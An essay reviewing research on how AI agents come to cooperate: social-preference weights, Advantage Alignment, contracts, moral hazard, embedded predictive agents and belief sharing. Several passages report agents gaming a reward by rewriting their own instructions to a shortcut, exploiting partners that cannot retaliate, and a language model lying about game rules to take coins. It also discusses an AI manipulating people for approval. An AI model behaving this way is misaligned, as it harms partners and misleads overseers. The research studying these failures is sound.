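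How large w must be for cooperation to be worthwhile depends on the game and on what the other player does. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives general thresholds for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, so it is worthwhile if w is above 2/3. The threshold falls to 1/4 when the other player defects, because cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4.

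| Weight on the other's payoff | Best move against a cooperator | Best move against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A cautious builder who picks the middle row, w = 0.5, gets an agent that takes advantage of kind partners and gives in to greedy ones. More generally, if the agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability q, it should cooperate when w > (1 + q) / (4 − q). The more likely it thinks its partner is to cooperate, the higher w must be for it to cooperate too.

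Other payoffs reverse this pattern. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, the thresholds are 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and an agent with w = 0.5 cooperates only if it expects cooperation. Hashidate shows that in games of this kind, the same players can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what they believe about each other. A builder choosing w therefore has to consider how well the agents predict one another.

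An agent with w above 2/3 can be exploited by anyone who doesn't share its values. A partner who always defects gets 5 every round while the agent gets 0. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness when they rewarded agents for the sum of both players' scores, which amounts to w = 1. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, they averaged 17.5 while their opponents averaged 50.6.

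An honest cooperator that demanded all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would still average 25 against a greedy player. The trained cooperators did worse than that, so they evidently gave up coins even when they had a winning hand. Sharing rewards is risky for an agent that will meet other people's agents, though it is reasonable for a builder who trains every agent in the system.

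### Cooperating on conditions

An agent that cooperates only with partners that treat it well is harder to exploit. One way to train such an agent is opponent shaping, in which it learns to act in ways that change how a learning co-player will behave later. LOLA, which introduced the idea in 2018, calculates how the agent's behaviour would alter the co-player's next learning step. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for language models.

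Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way. The advantage of an action is how much better an agent does by taking it than it would expect to do on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term that involves the other agent's advantage:

A\*(t) = A1(t) + βγ × A2(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A1(k)

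A1 and A2 are the two agents' advantages, and the sum covers all earlier moves k. The constant β sets the strength of the added term, and γ, which is slightly below 1, gives recent moves more weight than older ones.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. Ordinary training would discourage cooperation. If the agent's one earlier move had an advantage of +2, the new rule gives −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.86, so training reinforces cooperation. If the earlier move had an advantage of −2, the result is −5.86, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than before. For defecting, both current advantages have the opposite signs, so the results do too.

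| How the earlier move went for the agent | Cooperate now (own −1, other +3) | Defect now (own +1, other −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Well (+2) | +3.86 | −3.86 |
| Badly (−2) | −5.86 | +5.86 |

The factor that multiplies the partner's advantage plays the same role as w, but it changes with experience. Here it is 1.62 after a good move and −1.62 after a bad one. The rule trains the agent as if it valued its partner highly when things had gone well and wished the partner harm when they had not. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

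Duque and colleagues derive the formula entirely from self-interest. They assume that the co-player is learning to increase its own return and picks an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. An agent can then do better in the long run by making sure that its co-player gains from behaving helpfully. This reason for treating the co-player well would disappear if the co-player couldn't learn or respond. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term has no effect on two agents already at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Constant mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the rule can't move agents away from it once they have settled there.

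Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters eight times on each game. These are the average scores per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Pairing | Score of the agent named first | Score of its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on summed rewards, with its own kind | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on summed rewards, with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
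| Advantage Alignment, with its own kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, with one trained on summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained by Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation and in return lost little to greedy partners. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more reward. Simply prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two bargaining games.

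The last row of the table reveals the most about values. Agents trained by Advantage Alignment took more than their share from partners that always cooperated. The margin was wider in Split No-Comm, where they scored 134 to the cooperator's 102.7. The agents could exploit these partners safely because the partners would not retaliate, but an agent with a w close to 1 would have no reason to exploit them.

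The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced garbled output. Variety among partners also mattered, since agents in Split No-Comm turned greedy when they had no earlier versions of themselves to practise against. A finished agent needs no special information, but during training each agent's learning rule needs access to the other's rewards. A company can arrange this between its own models but can hardly do so with a competitor's.

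Opponent shaping does not necessarily benefit the co-player. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models learned to influence each other's learning through interaction alone, and Piche and colleagues point out that such agents can steer opponents into positions that are easy to exploit. Agents can also learn to cooperate without a special update rule if they have enough varied partners and can remember how each one behaves.

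### Changing the rules of the game

A builder can leave the agents selfish and change the game so that cooperating earns more than defecting. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must hand over 3 points to them. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 3 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 for defecting. Cooperation is now the best move for an agent with w = 0, whatever the other does.

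*CoopEval* (2026) compares four changes of this kind for language models: repeating the game, giving players a reputation, letting them sign contracts, and letting them delegate their move to a mediator, which acts based on which other players have also delegated. Such changes seem increasingly necessary, because recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, and those that reasoned better cooperated less.

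A contract can only cover what the parties can describe and check. In the fishing game described earlier, each agent could safely take 10 tons because the remaining stock doubled every month. If the stock grew by only half in some months, the five agents would have to leave 67 of the lake's 100 tons for it to recover, and each could take less than 7. A contract that can't refer to the growth rate has to set one limit for both kinds of month, so the agents will either deplete the lake in poor months or catch less than they safely could in good ones.

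In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) call such a group of situations an incontractible cell. The contract treats them all alike, but no single set of actions is best in all of them. Huang and colleagues proved that every available contract loses some welfare on average if the best outcome in some of these situations is never stable among selfish agents. Agents that care enough about total welfare can avoid this loss. As w approaches 1, each agent in effect tries to maximise everyone's payoff, and the best joint outcome becomes stable.

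The theorem's central condition is that no available contract can make the best outcome stable in the situations that matter. The theorem depends heavily on this condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails if a contract can cover everything or offer unlimited payments for the right result. The proof doesn't show how often real contracts fall short in this way. Goodwill can fill the gap only if agents know what the contract leaves out. For example, a kind agent that can't tell a good month from a poor one still won't know how much to fish.

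The experiments gave five language models a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which contracts could refer to whether a player cooperated but not to how much effort it made. Some models received an instruction to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, while a third set received neither. In some games the players could agree on a contract in ordinary language that nobody enforced. In others, software turned the agreement into code and enforced it. These are the average efficiency scores, where 100 means that the players always reached the best joint outcome:

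| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| None | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 60 points between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts. When contracts could cover everything that mattered, the gap shrank to 16 points, and the remaining gap might be due to chance. This supports the theory, although it isn't surprising that agents told to maximise total payoff score well on it.

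The middle row suggests a more hopeful conclusion about contracts. With no instruction about whose payoff to pursue, models went from 9.2 to 88.7 once they could discuss the game and agree on a contract, even one that nobody enforced. They seem to have had little goodwill towards a stranger they couldn't talk to, but a strong tendency to keep agreements. Huang and colleagues estimated each model's goodwill from how it played a simpler version without contracts. Their measure, λ, is the weight on the total payoff, including the agent's own, so it converts to w = λ / (1 + λ). This gives a w of 0.8 or more for the older GPT-4o and about 0.1 or lower for the other four models.

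In a fishing game with contracts, making all the agents prosocial raised the total catch nearly four times as much as an unenforced contract did. Enforced contracts didn't raise it at all, mainly because the models set limits that were far too cautious and rarely revised them. Selfish agents tried to exceed the enforced limit in 28% of rounds. But a single defector could still cause a collapse among the prosocial agents, which is a common problem with such agents.

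### Rewarding help or rewarding results

Economists call it moral hazard when an effort burdens the person who makes it, mostly benefits somebody else, and is hard for others to see. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this problem into a text game. Two agents each have several options with visible values, but one option in each set is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by making a query that carries a penalty of 0.10 and means giving up a local reward worth up to 0.35. It can then post a warning before both agents make their final choices. The team succeeds if each agent picks the best of its safe options.

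A query helps nobody unless a correct warning follows and the other agent acts on it. When Malenfant trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to imitate scripted episodes of helping, its query rate rose from 0.4% to 74.5%, but its teams succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Another small model, Gemma-2-2B, made queries in 77.8% of cases even before this training, and its teams never succeeded. The same training raised SmolLM3-3B's success rate from 0.9% to 64.7%. Training on helpful acts can therefore produce many more acts that look helpful without making anyone better off, so counting them doesn't show whether anyone benefited.

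Optimising for results can fail in the opposite way. Malenfant had Muse Spark 1.1, a commercial model, repeatedly rewrite its own instructions to raise the game's score, half of which comes from team success. The success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a shortcut that works because the option with the highest visible value is always unsafe in the standard game. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89% under the original instructions. When the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, the rate fell to zero, compared with 100% under the original instructions.

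Malenfant's own remedy replays each episode with and without the query, and gives credit only if the query improved the result under every possible arrangement of the hidden facts. Models trained this way kept querying when the regularity changed, although the smaller ones still often ignored the warnings they received.

In a simpler version, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the agent's share of the team's reward. At the standard query cost, a selfish agent should help only if its share is above 45%. At nine different query costs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started helping almost exactly where a selfish agent should. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where it would lose by helping, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. That looks like a positive w. But in the full game, Fable 5 made queries only 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded, so its willingness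 to help did not carry over to a very similar setting.

### Giving an agent a stake in another's needs

Animals don't receive points for each other's payoffs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tried something closer to the bodily drives that Pezzulo and colleagues consider important for human care. Each agent has an energy level to maintain and earns reward by reducing its drive, a number that grows as the energy level moves away from its target.

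The simplest experiment copies a study of capuchin monkeys. One agent has food and the other can't reach any. At each step, the agent with the food either eats, which keeps its own energy high, or passes the food, which restores its partner's energy. Passing carries a 10% risk that the passing agent's energy will drop. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends.

Yoshida and Man compared agents that knew nothing of their partner's state, agents that could observe it, and agents whose drive included half of their partner's:

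D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Agents that could only observe a partner's hunger rarely passed food and did no better than agents that knew nothing about the partner. Agents with the combined drive passed food often enough to keep both themselves and the partner alive. They learned to pass it when the partner needed it if they could see its energy level, and otherwise overfed the partner to be safe. The same pattern appeared in two other environments where the agents had to carry the food.

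Looking one step ahead helps explain the result. Low energy is equally bad for either agent, and passing food to a hungry partner is certain to remove one unit of the partner's need, with a 10% risk of creating one unit for the giver. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if w is above 0.1, and the designers set it to 0.5. The same weight would have been too low for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

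In another version, the agents did learn a social skill for themselves. They couldn't observe a partner's energy level directly but could see an expression that depended on it, rather like a face. Each agent learned to work out its own energy level from its own expressions, then used the same skill to read its partner's. This worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same way of expressing hunger, which a machine and a person don't share. A machine that responds to signs of distress could also respond to faked ones.

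### Would good company be enough?

These results fit an objection that Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI systems that would learn like the brain, has made for years. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines an observer watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants, what queuing leads to and that nobody minds, but this doesn't make the observer want to queue unless they already want ice cream. Similarly, learning what others think and feel doesn't by itself make an observer want to help them, since hunters use such knowledge against their prey.

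Most people feel some pull to do what others do and to care how others fare. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he regards as part of the brain's reward function. He argues that an agent without such drives might learn to cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperation serves it, but would have no reason to cooperate in the other 5%. The agents trained by Advantage Alignment fit this description fairly well. They cooperated with partners that could retaliate and exploited those that wouldn't.

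Byrnes also does not think a kind upbringing would be enough. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: Two paths forward* notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with terrible results. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that children tend to answer kindness with kindness because they evolved to, and that a machine would do so only if somebody designed it that way. Byrnes adds that an AI that keeps learning will eventually leave its training environment and may then settle into whatever behaviour suits its drives, as grown children often do.

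He does accept that upbringing matters. People from different cultures hold different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect does great damage, as it did in Romania's institutions. His formula for an AI with prosocial goals is suitable innate drives plus suitable experience. This is compatible with the weak version of the argument from social organisms, but not with the claim that social learning makes a world model "inherently prosocial".

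The best reply is that a model might acquire a kind of goodwill from text, with no innate drive behind it. Byrnes also concedes that a language model learns to write what it has seen people write, without needing any reward for doing so. If people often write kindly, the model will too, and Byrnes regards the apparent niceness of today's chatbots as some evidence that they really are nice. Kumar and colleagues' experiments, in which descriptions of exploitative people changed how a model treated others, suggest that text can at least take such goodwill away.

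But the reply holds only if later training doesn't remove that goodwill. Piche and colleagues' models started out cooperative but stopped cooperating when each player's reward depended only on its own score. Byrnes expects the same thing to happen on a larger scale, and argues that callous behaviour is already becoming more common as reward plays a bigger part in training language models. Builders who start from a language model may not need to create goodwill, but they do need to choose a reward that preserves it.

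Another possible reply is that evolution produced social drives in animals that lived among others, so a builder might find good ones by trying many reward functions in simulated societies and keeping those that lead agents to treat each other well. But the agents might then come to care about one another and not about people. Byrnes discusses a similar danger in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. People reliably sympathize with family members and not with bacteria, with many disputed cases in between, and nobody knows which beings a machine would sympathize with.

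The same post describes what could go wrong even if the AI cared about people. A powerful AI that cared only about how people feel might keep them permanently drugged. Byrnes would balance sympathy with a second drive, for the approval of people the AI admires, which in humans supports pride in being honest and helpful. The second drive has its own risks, including that the AI learns to manipulate the people whose approval it wants. Byrnes is also unsure whether human decency depends on some chance of getting caught. If it does, copying it into a machine far more powerful than us might not be enough.

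Yoshida and Man ran a small but direct test of whether knowing about another's need leads to helping. Observing a hungry partner was not enough to make their agents help. The designers chose the weight of 0.5. In these experiments, interaction alone never produced a weight on others' welfare that persisted when helping brought no return.

Still, rewarding an agent for something doesn't guarantee that the agent will come to value it. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they have learned to value something else, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug. Similarly, an agent rewarded for its partner's wellbeing might come to value that wellbeing, the act of handing over food, or the sight of a contented expression. These would be hard to tell apart in training if they always occurred together. Which one the agent comes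 to value depends on its experience, and a wider range of partners and situations would give it more chances to learn the difference.

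## Letting the world model include other agents and oneself

A builder can also leave the reward selfish and change what the agent predicts. Most of the agents described so far learned their behaviour from reward, and any knowledge of their partners was a by-product. A builder can instead train a single predictive model on everything the agent encounters, including other agents and sometimes the agent itself. This model learns about other agents along with the rest of the world, so it is the closest technical counterpart to Pezzulo and colleagues' idea that world models are social from the outset.

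An early attempt, *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023), put two agents in a small grid world with one patch of apples. An agent earns a reward for each apple it eats. Apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby, and once the last one is gone, no more grow. Agents can also fire a laser beam that temporarily removes the other agent from the game. Some agents used DreamerV2, a method that learns a compact model of how the environment changes and trains agents on that model's predictions. Others used two standard methods without a world model.

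The agents without world models were still emptying the patch after 2,000 episodes of training, while the DreamerV2 agents waited by the last apple until others had grown back. But when the researchers ran the learned model forward from chosen starting points, it predicted attacks on the other agent as well as the growth of apples. It showed the other agent as a blur over several squares, which reflected uncertainty about that agent's next move. Ríos and colleagues conclude that the agents treated each other as threats to attack. An attack leaves more apples for the attacker and removes the risk of being shot.

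The experiment shows that an agent can include another agent in its world model and sustain a shared resource without any goodwill towards that agent. It doesn't show how much the agents gained from modelling each other, because an agent needs to know only about apples to leave the last one alone.

### One model for moves, observations and rewards

Weis and colleagues built the other agent's behaviour into the prediction problem more directly. Their agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Players score 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does.

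A learning agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agent had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent it was facing.

For this, Weis and colleagues introduced a method called Predictive Policy Improvement. A small neural network reads the history of the game and predicts what comes next, including the agent's own move, its next observation and its reward. The network starts by learning from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. To choose a move, the agent uses the network as a simulator. It plays out 15 rounds after each option, adds up the predicted rewards, and adjusts its usual behaviour accordingly:

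π(a|x) ∝ p(a|x) × exp(β × Q(x,a))

Here x is the history so far, and p(a|x) is the probability the network gives to the agent making move a. Q(x,a) is the total reward predicted to follow that move, and β, set at 0.01, controls the size of the adjustment. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the network predicts that the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but cooperation comes out 10 points ahead in the simulated games. The adjustment multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(0.1), or about 1.105, which raises the probability from 50% to 52.5%. The agent then plays 20,000 games with its adjusted policy, and the researchers retrain the network from scratch on all the games so far. The network learns to predict the slightly improved behaviour, and the next adjustment starts from there. The researchers repeat this cycle 30 times.

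The network can't predict the next 15 rounds without some estimate of how this particular opponent responds, so training favours learning one, even though no component is labelled "opponent". The simulated future also includes the agent's own habits, because the same network predicts both sides' moves.

The agents learned to cooperate even though each agent's reward was only its own score. The result held across ten runs with different random starting points.

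### From inference to extortion to cooperation

To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages. They started with the two agents described earlier, one that adapts to its opponent and one that learned to extort the first.

For example, an extortionist might always defect after its partner defects, and cooperate 80% of the time after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 and gains an 80% chance of receiving 2 in the next round, for an average net gain of 0.6. If it always defected, it would earn nothing once the extortionist had responded. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, which earns it an average of 0.6 a round, while the extortionist averages 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

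If two of these extortionists meet, each cooperates only 80% as often as the other did in the previous round, and cooperation dies out. But each now faces the same terms it offers, so it would gain 0.6 for every extra time it cooperated. Learning can therefore push both to cooperate more, and if both come to always cooperate, each earns 1. The trained networks followed more complicated strategies but showed the same pattern. When Weis and colleagues paired two agents that had learned extortion, each got the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change from game to game.

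This cooperation is stable only while each agent keeps responding to how the other treats it. If one cooperated unconditionally, the other would earn more by defecting. The fixed strategies help to prevent unconditional cooperation, because an agent that meets them in half its games must keep identifying its opponent and adapting.

Each learning agent has two roles here. Within a game it adapts quickly, so others can influence it. Over many games its network changes slowly, which lets it learn to influence others. Earlier methods gave these roles to separate agents or, like Advantage Alignment, used a training rule that assumes how the co-player learns.

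Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. In one version, agents knew from the start whom they faced, because they received either a fixed opponent's probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. In another version, agents trained only against another learner. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

Agents that already know their co-player do not need to work out its strategy during the game, so they learn to adapt less, which gives others less influence over them. These agents had more accurate information about their co-players than the original agents did but cooperated less, which counts against the hope that better social information leads to better behaviour.

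The version without fixed strategies fits what happened to Piche and colleagues' language models, which became greedy when they trained against themselves. That version changed two things for the predictive agents, because the researchers also replaced the games used for pretraining with random moves. But agents that used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method with no such pretraining, also ended up defecting in the same test.

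The A2C agents also cooperated in the full set-up. A2C doesn't learn to predict what will happen in the game, and it treats the other player as part of the environment. So agents with a memory and varied opponents didn't need a joint model of moves, observations and rewards to cooperate in this game.

The predictive model may have made the process more reliable. When two A2C extortionists met in the staged experiment, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting. A2C was better at exploitation, however. Its extortionist earned about 1.25 a round from an adaptable victim, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation, while the predictive extortionist earned about 0.9.

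The experiment provides little evidence about whether social and physical knowledge should share one model, because the game has no physical world and an agent observes only the two players' moves. Ríos and colleagues' agents learned to shoot in a game where they did have to learn about apples and each other together.

### Predicting oneself as well

A theory published a few months earlier by many of the same researchers inspired the predictive method. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem that arises whenever agents model each other. If one agent predicts another that is predicting it, the first agent must also predict its own future behaviour. The two courteous robots at the doorway kept colliding because neither had a model that allowed for this.

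An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to different environments, which may contain other agents. None of these environments includes the agent's own policy. The agent predicts how each environment would respond to an action it is considering, and updates its beliefs only when it observes the result.

An embedded agent assigns probabilities to what Meulemans and colleagues call universes, each of which describes the agent's own behaviour along with everything else. After acting, the agent updates its beliefs on both its action and what it then observes. It therefore treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about the other agents there.

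Such evidence is useful when agents resemble each other. Two AI systems may run on the same underlying model, or have found similar solutions to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure the resemblance by how much the agent's own policy reveals about its environment:

S = log [ w(policy and environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ]

In this formula, w is the probability that the agent gives to each possibility (not the weight on others' welfare). Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two policies it might be running, and is certain that its co-player runs the same one. For each matching pair, the joint probability is 0.5, while the product of the separate probabilities is 0.25. The ratio is 2, which is one bit of information. If the two policies were unrelated, the ratio would be 1 and S would be zero.

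Meulemans and colleagues prove that if S is zero throughout, an embedded agent behaves just like an ordinary one. Its behaviour can differ only if it believes that it resembles something in its environment. This is a mathematical analogue of the idea that people understand someone reaching for a cup by simulating the movement themselves. Both mechanisms work best between similar agents.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between near-copies

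Suppose an embedded agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It believes that whichever move it makes, the other player will make the same one with probability q. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when the other matches and 0 otherwise. If it defects, it gets 1 when the other matches and 5 otherwise. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

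A selfish agent gets a higher expected reward from cooperating when 3q > 5 − 4q, where q is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. This is true when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. With a near-copy that matches its choice 90% of the time, the agent can expect 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At 60%, defecting is better, with an expected reward of 2.6 compared with 1.8 for cooperating.

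For a selfish agent to have a reason to cooperate, the other player's choice has to vary with its own, as a close copy's would. If 90% of the other players cooperate whatever the agent does, cooperating matches their choice 90% of the time and earns an average of 2.7, while defecting matches it only 10% of the time but earns 4.6.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. The two players move at the same time, so neither can affect the other's choice, and defecting gives each a better result whatever the other does. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Learning that it had cooperated would be good news because it would be evidence that its copy had cooperated too.

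Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential view for embedded agents. They argue that causal reasoning treats an action as an intervention from outside the world, when an embedded agent's decision is part of that world. An agent that ignores the evidence its own choice gives about others' choices predicts less accurately, and two perfect copies that reason this way both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. Someone who holds the causal view could accept all this and still say that, given what the copy is going to do, defecting would have earned more.

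An agent with a mistaken model can cooperate just as the embedded agent does. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent that wrongly believes its environment copies its moves, so it cooperates to make the other player cooperate. An observer could not tell from the cooperation alone which model an agent had.

Agents may also discover their similarity by playing repeated rounds. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Each starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy, and expects an unrelated agent to defect half the time. With these payoffs, an agent should cooperate only if q, the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, exceeds 3/4. A copy would always make the same choice and an unrelated agent would do so half the time, so each agent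 should cooperate once its belief that the other is a copy passes 1/2.

Both defect at first. Being identical, they always make the same move, and each match is further evidence. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^k)

This comes to 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

Their expectations about strangers can prevent this. Suppose each agent thinks that a fifth of unrelated agents always defect and that the rest defect half the time. A long run of mutual defection then fits a constant defector as well as it fits a copy, so the probability each agent assigns to facing a copy never rises above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36, and the two identical agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should start with a fairly strong belief in similarity, because a world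 with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. They prove that a prior favouring simple universes always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree.

Similarity can also make coordination harder. If two identical robots met at the doorway, each sure that the other would make the same choice, both would wait, since going would mean a collision. They would need a way to break the tie, such as choosing at random.

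### What the agents converge to

In their main convergence result, Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in infinitely repeated games where every player sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs. At this equilibrium, each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, which assign the right probabilities to everything that actually happens. The result holds even though all the agents keep learning, which violates the assumption of a fixed environment in much of reinforcement-learning theory.

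The central condition is that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe with a probability above zero, which game theorists call a grain of truth. The agent must also give some probability to every possible history, so that it can work out what would follow from actions it never takes.

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee, because the true universe includes the agents. Suppose Ann's hypotheses don't include Ben's actual policy. Adding it changes Ann's beliefs, which may change her best policy to one that Ben's hypotheses don't include. Adding that policy to Ben's hypotheses may then change his policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this endless revision with a mathematical construction that already includes agents who use it. But no computer can run the construction exactly, and all the agents have to use the same version. The researchers expect practical systems, such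 as neural networks, to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

The equilibrium need not be good. The identical agents that defected forever were also in equilibrium, since their predictions about each other were correct. In more realistic environments, where agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, the paper shows that any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent wrongly convinced that changing its behaviour would bring disaster will never change it, and so will never discover its mistake.

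Embedded agents may be especially prone to this trap, because an agent can take its own deviation as a sign that it lives in a bad world. Random exploration would help the agent escape, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that such exploration can be dangerous.

### Pooling beliefs through language

So far, the agents have had to infer each other's strategies from moves, but they could also tell each other what they believe. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulate this using active inference, a theory in which agents revise their beliefs and choose their actions to keep their model of the world consistent with what they observe. Friston and Parr also wrote *Shared worlds, shared minds* with a third author.

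The paper's motivating example is three birds watching for predators. Each has a different view, and if they call out what they believe, all of them can know more than any one of them could see. In the simulations, three agents with different views of the same scene broadcast their beliefs to each other. Every agent has the same model, which predicts what an agent would see from its position and what it would hear if another agent held a given belief, so hearing the others informs it about the scene much as extra views would.

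Friston and colleagues then removed parts of this common ground. A newcomer that didn't know the language, like a child among adults, learned it by seeing the scenes, hearing the others, and keeping count of which signals went with which states of the world. In the last simulation, none of the three agents started with a language, and they developed one as they watched the same scenes.

The simulations support the idea that agents in a shared world can develop a shared way of talking about it. They are weaker evidence that agents will come to share a model of the world, because these agents divide the world into the same kinds of states from the start and have to learn only the words. A person and a machine may well lack that common starting point. *Shared worlds, shared minds* expresses the hope that interaction will help create it. The earlier *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from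 First Principles* (2022) goes further, claiming that any group of agents that keep gathering evidence for their own models will come to share at least parts of a model through interaction, and sets the goal of extending human culture to artificial agents.

Sharing beliefs can also make agents worse informed. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent's belief mixes what it has seen with what it already assumed. If two agents began with the same assumption, each will count that assumption again whenever the other shares a belief based on it.

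Suppose two agents both think, because of the same old rumour, that an object is in the kitchen with probability 0.6 and in the hall with probability 0.4. The odds are 1.5 to 1. Each tells the other and treats what it hears as fresh evidence, so the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. Each further exchange squares the odds again, so the probability they give to the kitchen rises from 0.60 to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, even though neither has looked there.

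Çatal and colleagues found this echo chamber in simulated agents searching for an object on a network of locations. They also found what they call self-doubt. Four agents began with a strong, false belief that the object was at one location. Each eventually went there and didn't find the object, but none could rule the location out because the others' messages outweighed its own observations.

Their remedy is for each agent to share only what its latest observation implies, so beliefs don't change unless an agent looks. In the simulation, an agent at the right location sees the object 80% of the time, and an agent anywhere else thinks it sees the object 20% of the time. If one agent looks in the kitchen and sees nothing, it reports that this result is four times as likely if the object is elsewhere. Both agents then divide their odds that the object is in the kitchen by 4, from 1.5 to 0.375,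 which lowers the probability to 0.27.

This stopped both the echo chamber and the self-doubt. In trials from ordinary starting points, agents that shared evidence found the object about as often as those that shared beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. The remedy therefore mainly protects a group that starts out wrong. It resembles the sensible rule that people should say what they saw as well as what they think. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* applies similar mathematics to a psychiatric disorder in which two people share a delusion. In its model, one person's influence comes to outweigh the other's own senses and expectations.

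The speakers in these simulations are all sincere because they share a goal or have no reason to mislead, so a listener can safely trust them. When interests conflict, a speaker may lie, as Piche and colleagues' small language model did about the rules of rock-paper-scissors to take its partner's coins. An agent that readily adopts others' beliefs would be easy to exploit in this way.

### Weak partners, copies and strangers

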